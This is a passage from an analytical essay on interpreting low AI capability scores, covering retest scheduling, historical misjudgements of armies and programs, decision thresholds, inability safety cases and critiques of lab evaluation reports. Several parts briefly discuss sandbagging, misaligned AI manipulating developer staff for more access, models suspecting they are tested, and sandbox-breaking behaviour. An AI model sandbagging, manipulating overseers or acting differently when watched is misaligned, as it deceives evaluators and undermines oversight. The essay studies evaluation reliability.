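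Readers often can't tell from the abstract which models a low score applies to. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class rather than about the models tested. Even in the full text, only about a fifth of the papers on models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on.

None of this makes the findings wrong. They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they didn't rerun any of the tests with newer models, which might fail in the same way. They also found no clear difference in the age of the models used by papers with negative and positive conclusions, so pessimistic papers don't seem especially prone to using outdated models. Still, a model's age matters more when it fails than when it succeeds. If an old model could do a task, some current model very probably can too, but an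 old model's failure is much weaker evidence about current models.

### How quickly some low scores expired

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The corrections explain little of this rise. Across all of FrontierMath, 42% of problems had errors. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the sound problems.

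Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark. By early September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard harness. The original scores may well still be accurate for the models of July 2025 and March 2026, but the broader conclusion that AI couldn't do these tasks no longer holds.

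These two cases are extreme. Scores on new benchmarks often start near zero because designers deliberately look for tasks that current models fail. Scores on other benchmarks have risen slowly. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked the extra training, about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The reasoning models did hardly any better on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can guess where a photo was taken, or on a creative writing test. These comparisons date from August 2025, so they don't show that progress on either is still slow.

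Epoch AI suggests that developers find it easier to train models on tasks with answers a program can check, such as most maths problems, than on tasks without them, such as creative writing. On GeoBench, the limit may have been the models' ability to interpret images, or developers may have put less effort into it. The company's repair tasks come with automatic tests, so its low score could quickly become out of date. A low score for code that maintainers would accept might stay valid longer, since that is harder to check automatically.

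### Turning a margin into a retest date

Suppose the security team finds that its agent has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours, and it would become concerned at 16 hours. If horizons double every $D$ months, the time it takes to get from a horizon $h$ to a level of concern $L$ is

$$T = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{h}\right).$$

Going from 2 hours to 16 takes three doublings. The table shows how long they would take under four published estimates. The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and describes progress since 2024.

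| Doubling time | What it describes | Time from 2 to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 24 months |
| 4.7 months | Cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 14 months |
| 4 months | METR's software tasks at 80% reliability, as AISI calculates it | 12 months |
| 89 days | METR's software tasks at 50% reliability | 9 months |

AISI revised its estimate between November and February, which shortened this margin by ten months even though the agent had not changed. The security team should plan with the shortest credible figure, which gives it 267 days.

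The team can't wait the full 267 days before testing again. If it needs 60 days to run a new test and respond to it, and reserves one doubling (89 days) to allow for tools and prompts that its testers missed, 118 days remain. After a test on 1 October 2026, the next should start by 27 January 2027.

One doubling may be too small a reserve if the test used a low token cap. When AISI allowed more tokens, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. If this agent's horizon also rose sevenfold, it would be 0.19 doublings from the level of concern, or 17 days at the fastest rate. The team should test with a large token budget before it calculates any dates.

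If the January test finds a horizon of 3 hours, the same calculation puts the next test 66 days later. If it finds a horizon of about 5 hours, there is no time for another test, and the team should start putting safeguards in place even though its level of concern is 16 hours.

### When the trend doesn't apply

Doubling times describe the best model available at each date, so an unchanged model doesn't improve at that rate. The nine-month estimate is relevant only if the company expects to replace its model with newer ones that follow the trend. Even then, capability would jump each time the model was replaced. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview already complete nearly all of AISI's longest cyber tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours. A company that switched to one of these from a model with a 2-hour time horizon could lose most of its margin in a day.

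The trend may also change. AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and it has timed few people on them, so estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, which suggests the trend doesn't depend on a single result. But GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than the trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or part of a faster trend.

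Epoch AI's index shows a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 since. Progress could slow just as unexpectedly. The security team would then run some unnecessary tests, which is usually a smaller problem than finding out too late that progress has accelerated.

Some events should prompt a retest whatever the date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any material change to the model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release method. The security team should also retest after changes outside the company's control, such as the publication of a harness that greatly improves a similar model, or a fall in token prices that lets attackers afford a larger budget than the test used.

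The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines both approaches. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of the models with the greatest risks run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, fully assess the model before putting it on the market, and monitor it afterwards. Company policies can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it didn't specify how often to run evaluations. The same framework received 25% for how it allows for post-training enhancements, because it recognised the uncertainty but didn't say how large the safety margin was.

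The engineering team can use a simpler schedule, because if it relies on an outdated low score, it only misses repairs that a better agent could have made. The team can rerun the 35 tasks whenever its provider releases a new model, and each rerun uses at most 70 million tokens under the existing cap.

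## Past cases of a poor early showing

Scheduled retests allow for an agent that improves, but some people distrust low scores simply because they remember armies and machines that did badly at first and later beat the people who had dismissed them. These cases help explain how inferring limited capability from a poor early result goes wrong, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does.

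There are three common explanations when an opponent turns out to be stronger than a poor early showing suggested. The conditions may have hidden what the opponent could already do, the opponent may have improved afterwards, or observers may have ignored evidence against their low estimate. The explanation matters because observers who misjudged the opponent's ability at the time needed a better test, while those who judged it correctly but didn't foresee its improvement needed a later one.

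### The Red Army in Finland

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939 with about 450,000 troops. Stalin wanted the campaign over within three weeks. *Breaking the Mannerheim Line* (Gady, 2023) reports that the officer organising the artillery's ammunition had orders to plan for no more than 12 days. In the Soviet leadership's review after the war, one political officer recalled that in wargames "we reached Vyborg in no time at all, with a break for lunch" (translated in Tank Archives, *Winter War Tank Discussion, Part 1*, 2015).

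In December, mobile Finnish infantry surrounded Soviet columns on forest roads, cut them into pieces and destroyed them. The Soviets lost an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 men around Suomussalmi and the Raate Road. Many divisions had casualties as high as 70% by the end of the month. On 31 December, the German General Staff concluded that the Russian "mass" was "no match for an army, with modern equipment and superior leadership".

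The General Staff wrote this a month into a war that lasted 105 days. On 7 January, Stalin put Semyon Timoshenko in command, and Timoshenko had 25 days to prepare a new offensive. He dropped the first plan's deep tank thrusts and concentrated on the narrow strip north-west of Leningrad that the Finns had fortified with the Mannerheim Line. He assembled 600,000 men and 2,800 guns there and attached artillery observers with radios to the assault units. The 123rd Rifle Division rehearsed its attack three times on a full-size copy of the Finnish positions.

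The changes worked. In December, Soviet attacks on the line gained a few hundred metres at most. *The Winter War (1939-1940)* (Quist, 2020) reports that on 11 February the 123rd Division advanced 1,200 metres and destroyed 32 fortifications. The Finnish general Harald Öhquist wrote in his log that the Russian infantry attacking in small groups were "well trained and valiant". Finland signed a peace treaty on 12 March and gave up territory.

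Quist, a US Marine officer, wrote his thesis to show how well the Red Army had adapted, but he also describes its continuing failures. Two attempts to outflank the Finns across frozen water ended badly, and commanders were slow to exploit gaps in the Finnish line. It is also hard to tell how much of February's success came from better tactics and how much from the extra men and guns. Öhquist's log is better evidence of improvement than the distance gained, because it describes how the attackers fought.

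The December showing was also partly unrepresentative. The winter was the second coldest in Finland since 1828, and the Red Army had not prepared for it. Defending Soviet territory against Germany would be easier in some ways than attacking through a subarctic forest, but harder in others, since the Finnish army was small and short of modern weapons. The result in Finland therefore could not put an upper limit on how well the Red Army would do against Germany.

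### Evidence on the other side

A few months earlier, the Red Army had won a large battle against Japan at Khalkhin Gol, on the border between Mongolia and Japanese-held Manchuria. According to HistoryNet, the Soviets and their Mongolian allies won the first large clash, in May 1939, but later fought clumsily. In early July, their commander, Georgi Zhukov, lost many tanks in uncoordinated attacks on Japanese infantry. Seven weeks later, he pinned the Japanese centre with infantry and artillery while his tanks went round both flanks to encircle it.

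The Japanese had seen reinforcements moving east, but they expected no major attack because they assumed the Soviets had the same limits they did. Japanese doctrine held that large operations were impossible more than 200 miles from a railway, and Japan's army in Manchuria had only 800 trucks. The Soviets used more than 4,200 trucks to carry 55,000 tons of supplies 400 miles from the nearest railhead. Goldman, in *The Forgotten Soviet-Japanese War of 1939*, estimates that more than three-quarters of Japan's ground forces at the front died in the fighting.

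At Khalkhin Gol, the Red Army showed that it could coordinate tanks, artillery and aircraft on a large scale, at least under a good commander on open ground. It also showed that it could correct its mistakes within weeks. In 1941, the German ambassador in Tokyo told Berlin that Japan's generals thought it too risky to join the war against the Soviet Union, given their experience at Khalkhin Gol and the strong Soviet resistance to Germany.

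It is unclear whether German planners studied Khalkhin Gol and dismissed it or hardly looked at it. Historians also differ on the General Staff's views. Gady writes that it never revised its verdict of December 1939. But *Germany and the Second World War*, as quoted in a post in the forum discussion *Quantitative research on demographic measurables and combat effectiveness*, says that reports on the Red Army in Poland, Finland and Bessarabia suggested a gigantic war machine about to correct its faults. If that summary is accurate, "never revised" is too strong, and some of the blame belongs to planners who disregarded their own side's reports.

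The Soviets were working on those faults. In his *Memorandum to the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU* (1940), Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, People's Commissar of Defense, reported that the army had set up 27 new infantry schools because it was short of commanders. He wrote that the war with Finland had shown that the army had too few engineers and that their equipment was obsolete. Timoshenko replaced him that month and introduced stricter discipline and more realistic training, but the reforms were far from complete when Germany attacked in June 1941.

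### What the Germans expected in 1941

The historian Robert Service writes in *The Red Army in Finland* that the army's appalling performance there made Hitler more confident that it would be easy to defeat. The next table compares German expectations with what happened. Its troop and division figures come from *Rejecting Catastrophe*, by the military historian Geoffrey Megargee.

| | German expectation | What happened |
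|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops at the start | 2 million | More than 5 million |
| Soviet divisions | About 200 | 401 on 1 August 1941, after the loss of 46 |
| Length of the campaign | 11 to 14 weeks | Nearly four years |

The Germans underestimated the size of the Red Army because of poor intelligence, not because of how well it had fought in Finland. Voroshilov's memorandum counted 3,886,329 men on 1 May 1940. He proposed reducing the army to 3.2 million, still far more than the Germans believed it had a year later. The memorandum was top secret, so the Germans were not ignoring a figure they knew.

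The low estimate of the Red Army's fighting quality, based on the fighting in Finland, was largely right for 1941. By 1 July, the Germans had killed or captured more than 400,000 Soviet soldiers in the central sector alone. They took over 600,000 prisoners around Kiev in September, and the Soviets lost another million men in the first phase of the German offensive against Moscow.

On 3 July, Franz Halder, Chief of the German General Staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had probably won the campaign within fourteen days. On 11 August, he wrote that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". The Germans had expected about 200 Russian divisions but had already counted 360. He noted that these divisions were badly equipped by German standards and often badly led, but that whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Russians fielded another dozen.

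Megargee warns that Halder edited his diary heavily after the war, so the August entry may make him look more perceptive than he was. The July entry is less suspect because it makes him look foolish. The Soviet figures still support the substance of the August entry. The Red Army formed 144 new divisions by 1 August, about three for each one it had lost.

German planners had therefore drawn a conclusion about the war from evidence about battles. The fighting in Finland was relevant to how a Soviet division would do against a German one, but it had little bearing on how many divisions the Soviets could raise or whether their government would collapse after a defeat. Megargee can explain the belief in a collapse only by the Germans' racist attitudes. The security team would make a similar mistake if it accurately measured the agent's success rate per attempt but forgot that an attacker can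 make thousands of attempts.

Even clear contrary evidence did little to change the German plans. By November, German infantry divisions were at 65% of full strength and armoured divisions at 35%, but the army's senior leaders still believed that one more blow would finish the Soviets. In December, Zhukov's counter-offensive drove the Germans back from Moscow. Part of his force came from the Far East, which Stalin could safely weaken once he knew that Japan would not attack.

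### American troops at Kasserine

In February 1943, German and Italian forces broke through American positions in Tunisia and pushed the Americans back through the Kasserine Pass. It was the US Army's first large battle against the Germans, and roughly 6,000 Americans were killed, wounded or missing. Harold Alexander, the British general who had just taken command of the Allied ground forces there, reported that the American troops were soft, inexperienced and poorly trained. Some British soldiers called them "our Italians". Alexander at first planned to give the Americans only a minor part in the final offensive.

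His description was fair at the time. But some of the failure was due to the American corps commander, Lloyd Fredendall, who directed the battle from a headquarters far behind the front and had placed units on hills too far apart to support one another. George Patton replaced him in early March, and on 23 March the corps stopped an attack by a German armoured division at El Guettar.

In April, another American division, the 34th, failed to take its objective at Fondouk, and Alexander wanted to send it to the rear for retraining. Omar Bradley, the new corps commander, asked to keep the division and assigned it to take Hill 609, the most difficult position in his sector. It captured the hill on 1 May, and the corps entered the port of Bizerte six days later.

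Alexander's main error was to expect retraining to take longer than it did. He had reason for caution, since the Americans failed at Fondouk after succeeding at El Guettar. Their later successes also make their improvement look greater than it was, because by May the Germans in Tunisia were short of fuel and ammunition.

### Poker, desert driving and Go

In 2015, four professional poker players won 732,713 chips from Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon University program, over 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The organisers called this a statistical tie because the margin was too small to rule out luck at the usual 95% level. In January 2017, the university's next program, Libratus, won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands against four professionals, two of whom had played in the earlier match. The big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets, was 100 chips in both matches, so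 the university's programs went from losing 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands to winning 14.7.

Before the second match, betting sites offered odds of about 4 to 1 against Libratus. Claudico was probably weaker than the professionals, but it was a mistake to treat its score as a forecast for its successor. Libratus was a new program, built with 15 million core-hours of computing, compared with 2 to 3 million for Claudico. It worked out its play for the later betting rounds in much finer detail during the hand, and each night it repaired weaknesses that the professionals had been exploiting.

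In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. None finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles completed its 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 starters got further than the best vehicle had the year before.

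People who said in 2004 that the vehicles couldn't cross a desert were right about those vehicles. But some of the failures came from faults that teams could repair in 18 months, and new teams entered with better software. The 2005 result was also easy to overinterpret, because the course had no ordinary traffic or pedestrians. It took about 15 more years before the public could hail a driverless taxi in even one American suburb.

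Lee Sedol's case is a little different, because the program he underrated had won its earlier match. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. Lee, one of the strongest players in the world, studied those games and predicted that he would beat the program 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1 in March 2016.

Lee may have judged the October version correctly. Fan had won two of five faster, informal games against it, which a player of Lee's strength would hardly have found alarming. DeepMind later gave the October version a rating of 3,144 on the Elo scale, a system in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result, and the March version a rating of 3,739. A gap of $d$ points gives the stronger player an expected score of

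$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

which for 595 points is about 97%. The new version would therefore have beaten the old one in nearly every game. Ratings that rest largely on games between programs may exaggerate the difference against people, but the improvement was large.

Lee said before the match that DeepMind would have updated the program, but that four or five months was not enough time for it to challenge him. He expected some improvement but underestimated it. The October games may also not have shown the program's full strength. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it played safely when it was ahead of its weaker opponent.

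### When the poor showing predicted well

Italy invaded Greece from Albania on 28 October 1940. Within weeks, the Greek army had stopped the attack and pushed the Italians back into Albania, and a second Italian offensive in March 1941 also failed. Observers concluded that the Italian army was weak, and most of its later campaigns supported that conclusion. Between December 1940 and February 1941, a much smaller British and Commonwealth force captured about 130,000 Italian soldiers in Egypt and Libya. Italy's main force in East Africa surrendered in May 1941, and its army in southern Russia collapsed in the winter of 1942–43.

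The Italian army was weak, even though there were good excuses for its defeat in Greece. It had attacked in the mountains in bad weather with too few troops, and Mussolini had sent many experienced soldiers home just before the invasion. These excuses were true, and as reasonable as those for the Red Army in Finland. But the army also lacked modern tanks, trucks and fuel, and Italian industry couldn't supply them quickly. The estimate of the army's strength was too low for some units, such as the Ariete armoured division and the Folgore parachute division, which fought well in North Africa.

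A machine example is IBM's attempt to adapt Watson, which had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to cancer care. In 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM on a system that would recommend treatments. The project ran late, and the hospital let it lapse in 2016 after spending more than $62 million without using the system to treat patients. University of Texas auditors examined the spending, not the quality of the system's advice, so their report alone didn't show that the technology was poor. But doctors elsewhere criticised a related product, Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

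Watson's poor showing was good evidence in 2016 that it would not transform cancer care, but little evidence of what other systems would soon be able to do. Within a few years, language models built on different methods could give useful answers to medical questions.

The causes of a failure seem to matter more than its size. An army with enough men and equipment can correct inexperience, bad positioning and missing rehearsals in weeks, but it can't fix a shortage of trucks and fuel that quickly. The company can likewise ask what it would take to remove each cause of its agent's failure, and whether anyone has the means and a reason to do it. This is a reasonable guide for an investigation, but it comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known.

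### Why these cases can't give a base rate

Gady wrote about the Winter War in February 2023 partly to warn against underrating Russian forces in Ukraine. The comparison is a useful reminder to check whether an army is adapting. It can't be used to estimate how likely an army is to improve after a poor start, because nobody picked the Winter War at random from all the wars that began badly for one side.

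Suppose that 1,000 armies, machines and projects made a poor early showing, and that 100 of them later did much better than observers had predicted. Surprises make good stories, so people might remember 50 of those 100. They might remember only 18 of the 900 that stayed weak. Among the remembered cases, the share of surprises is then

$$\frac{50}{50 + 18} \approx 74\%,$$

although the true rate is 10%. Adding more famous cases would not help, because they would come from the same biased source. The benchmarks on which scores rose fastest attract attention in the same way. The cases in which a poor showing predicted well are no better for this purpose, since they too were selected for their outcomes.

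Estimating a base rate of recovery requires a list of cases chosen without regard to what happened later. The list might contain every army that lost its first major battle in any war since 1900, or every machine that scored below some threshold in a fixed set of contests. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a recovery and how long to wait for it, and they would count projects that closed as well as those that continued. They would also need forecasts written at the time, because a later success is surprising only if people expected failure. If 15 of 50 cases on the list recovered, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%.

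The 2004 desert race provides a very small sample of this kind, because its starters were listed before anyone knew the 2005 results. Of the 15 teams that failed, only two had a vehicle that finished the next year (13%, with an interval from about 2% to 40%). The other finishers, including the winner from Stanford University, were entered by teams that had not raced in 2004. So it was usually right to predict that a particular losing team would fail again, but wrong to predict that every vehicle would.

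The security team should therefore decide whether it wants to know about this agent or about any agent an attacker could obtain, because the base rates may be very different. It could start its own list by recording every agent that repairs fewer than 10% of the faults and retesting each after six months under the same conditions. If 3 of 12 such agents later repaired at least 30% of the faults, the estimated recovery rate would be 25%, with an interval from about 5% to 57%. To learn about the wider field, the team would also need to test the best new agent available at each date, whoever made it.

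## How low scores are used in release decisions

The company's engineering team must use the agent's scores to decide whether to buy the agent, and its security team must use them to decide whether customers can have it without special safeguards. The two teams could agree on how likely the agent is to have an ability and still be right to decide differently, because their mistakes have different consequences.

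### How low the probability must be

Let $p$ be the probability, after all the evidence, that the system has the capability. A false alarm means treating the system as capable when it isn't, at a cost of $C_f$. A miss means treating it as incapable when it is capable, at a cost of $C_m$. Treating it as incapable has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,C_m < (1-p)\,C_f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

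For the engineering team, a false alarm is buying an agent that can't do the work, and a miss is turning down one that can. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 50%. For the security team, a false alarm is an unnecessary delay or safeguard, and a miss is a dangerous release. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1%.

In the earlier Bayesian calculation, failing a test that reveals the capability 90% of the time lowered a 50% belief to 9%. That is low enough for the purchase, but the release requires a belief below 1%. To reach that from 50%, the security team would need a test that reveals the capability at least 99% of the time. From 10%, a test that reveals it about 91% of the time would be enough.

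The rule also limits what further testing is worth. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $100,000 and a miss would cost $9.9 million. If there is a 9% chance that the safeguards are needed, adding them has an expected cost of $91,000 and leaving them out has an expected cost of $891,000, so the team should add them. A perfect test could save the team at most $91,000. For the engineering team, if each mistake would cost $100,000, a perfect test is worth at most $9,000. These figures assume that the safeguards work and that a correct decision costs nothing extra.

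Nobody knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk for this sort of reason, arguing that nobody can yet evaluate numerical limits reliably for advanced AI. But a rough ratio is often enough to make the decision. If a miss is between 50 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is between 2% and 0.2%, and a 9% belief is too high throughout that range.

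It matters more whose losses the formula counts. A developer loses revenue from an unnecessary delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous release falls on other people. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, a ratio of 99 becomes 9.9 and the limit rises from 1% to 9.2%. The developer would then release a model that it believed had a 9% chance of being dangerous.

### From a claim of inability to a test score

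A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulated industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, based on the claim that the system is safe because it can't cause the harm in question.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, explains the idea by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant. The alternatives are that he is in jail (control), that he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or that the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). The inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. It consists of six claims:

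1. Testers have identified the strategies that users or the system itself could follow to cause the harm.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out the ability to do such tasks.
5. The system will stay unable to do them for as long as it is deployed.
6. The testers are about as good as users, and as the system, at thinking of harmful strategies.

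A low score is evidence only for the third claim. The fourth claim is the hardest to check, because researchers have a poor understanding of when fine-tuning works. It may fail, for instance, because there are too few human examples or because the system's best method differs from the one they show. *Safety Cases* prefers training on worked examples to reinforcement learning, which rewards successes the system happens to produce and so teaches little if the system never succeeds. It rates inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to last, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

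The cyber template of Goemans and colleagues divides the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into two claims, one about known kinds of attack and one about new kinds. Low scores can support only the first, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. For new kinds of attack, the template requires monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline, but a developer can't take a system offline after publishing its weights.

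For known kinds, the developer describes who attacks, what they target, and how. The template's example is the non-expert mentioned earlier, whom the system might raise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are puzzles in which the player retrieves a hidden piece of text from a computer system. One set tests finding faults and another tests exploiting them. Testers measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without AI. The claim stands if non-experts using the system score below the apprentices. A "low" score is therefore one below a human reference point. If apprentices solve 20% of the puzzles, a score of 15% for non-experts using the system supports the claim, and 25% defeats it.

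The developer then has to show that its elicitation was good enough for the attacker in question and that the system wasn't sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly, and that a state may have better training data than the evaluators.

The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future. Probabilities would show how quickly doubts add up. If an argument needs six independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six hold is only 74%. If one claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, though the system isn't necessarily dangerous.

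Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, apply the same approach to a system that might talk its developer's employees into giving it more access. They distinguish direct arguments, in which the system fails realistic attempts at manipulation, from indirect ones, which rely on a missing skill. As an example of a direct standard, they suggest 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task. With no successes, this requires

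$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}600$$

attempts per task. Realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so few developers could meet this standard soon.

The indirect argument needs less testing. Its candidate skills are understanding one's own situation, planning over many steps, and working out what other people think and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this argument weaker and recommend keeping a safety margin, because the list may be incomplete and strength in one skill may make up for weakness in another. For example, a system that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

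### The criticism of company reports in 2025

Developers rarely set out an argument this fully. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies seldom said which results would have changed their minds.

Some of the scores weren't low. OpenAI's o3 did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but didn't explain why these scores fell short of that. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level security puzzles, and OpenAI didn't say what share would have indicated danger. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests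 of knowledge about dangerous weapons without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a weaker model could be too.

Other scores were low partly because of how the models were tested. On some tasks from RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic said the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because it thought people could probably raise a 10% success rate easily, but later it too reported single attempts.

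Another of his examples is GPT-4 Turbo, which scored low on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 but much higher with Project Naptime's harness. He doesn't think the model was dangerous. Meta's conclusion was true, but the same reasoning would have led it to judge a dangerous model safe.

Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of weak elicitation because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem was. He also accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety. One reader defended high thresholds by arguing that tests don't require the long memory and continual learning that real work does. This is a fair reason not to be alarmed by a high score, but a company that relies on it should still say what result would alarm it. Stein-Perlman asks for little more than that and thinks it should be easy to provide.

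### What the companies changed

Some later reports are easier to check. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. An outsider who sees only the scores can't get that assurance.

In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among its limitations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

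Companies have also stopped relying on low scores for some decisions. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported that the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people acquire weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic later committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on capability assessments it called "difficult and subjective". Under the decision rule, even a small probability of danger justifies a report, because writing one takes little effort compared with the harm a miss could do. There is then little point in arguing about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

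A more worrying reason for the change is that models now get nearly full marks on many of the tests. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model scored nearly full marks on many concrete evaluations. It adds that Anthropic's new policy puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds, and that the company's finding of low overall risk involved judgement calls. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI put much of its emphasis on safeguards, including classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. In the terms of *Safety Cases*, both companies have been moving from inability arguments to control arguments.

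A safety case may also need evidence about the organisation behind it. AISI, some of whose researchers helped write the cyber template, gives safety culture and staff training as examples. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough (Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His resignation is a reason to want outsiders to check how companies interpret scores, though it doesn't show that any score was wrong.

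### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model is at CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and at CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Since June 2026, Anthropic has placed its leading models at CB-1 and below CB-2, but not with full confidence. It called its finding for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it put Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2, and it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

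The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to cover assistance to teams with moderate resources and expert support. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. This seems harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A reader who compares findings from before and after the change should check that "below CB-2" means the same thing in both.

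The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how much judgement the finding requires. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), expert teams used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

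The low feasibility score is fairly good evidence that the model can't yet replace a top expert, especially since experts were helping it, but weaker evidence of an upper limit on its capability. The teams had trouble with the product and its tools, and if a determined group could have fixed those problems, the resulting failures were spurious. A real weapons programme would also have months, while the participants apparently had hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

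Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint a year and a half earlier. Without an answer, models could reach CB-2 through a series of modest improvements, with no single result looking decisive. Comparisons with earlier models have a similar weakness. In July, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 partly by noting that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, so any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

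OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, also from November, includes new biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that seven academics hadn't yet published, so the model can't answer from memory. That deals with one cause of misleadingly high scores, but 21 results are too few for a low score to rule out much. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory.

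### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

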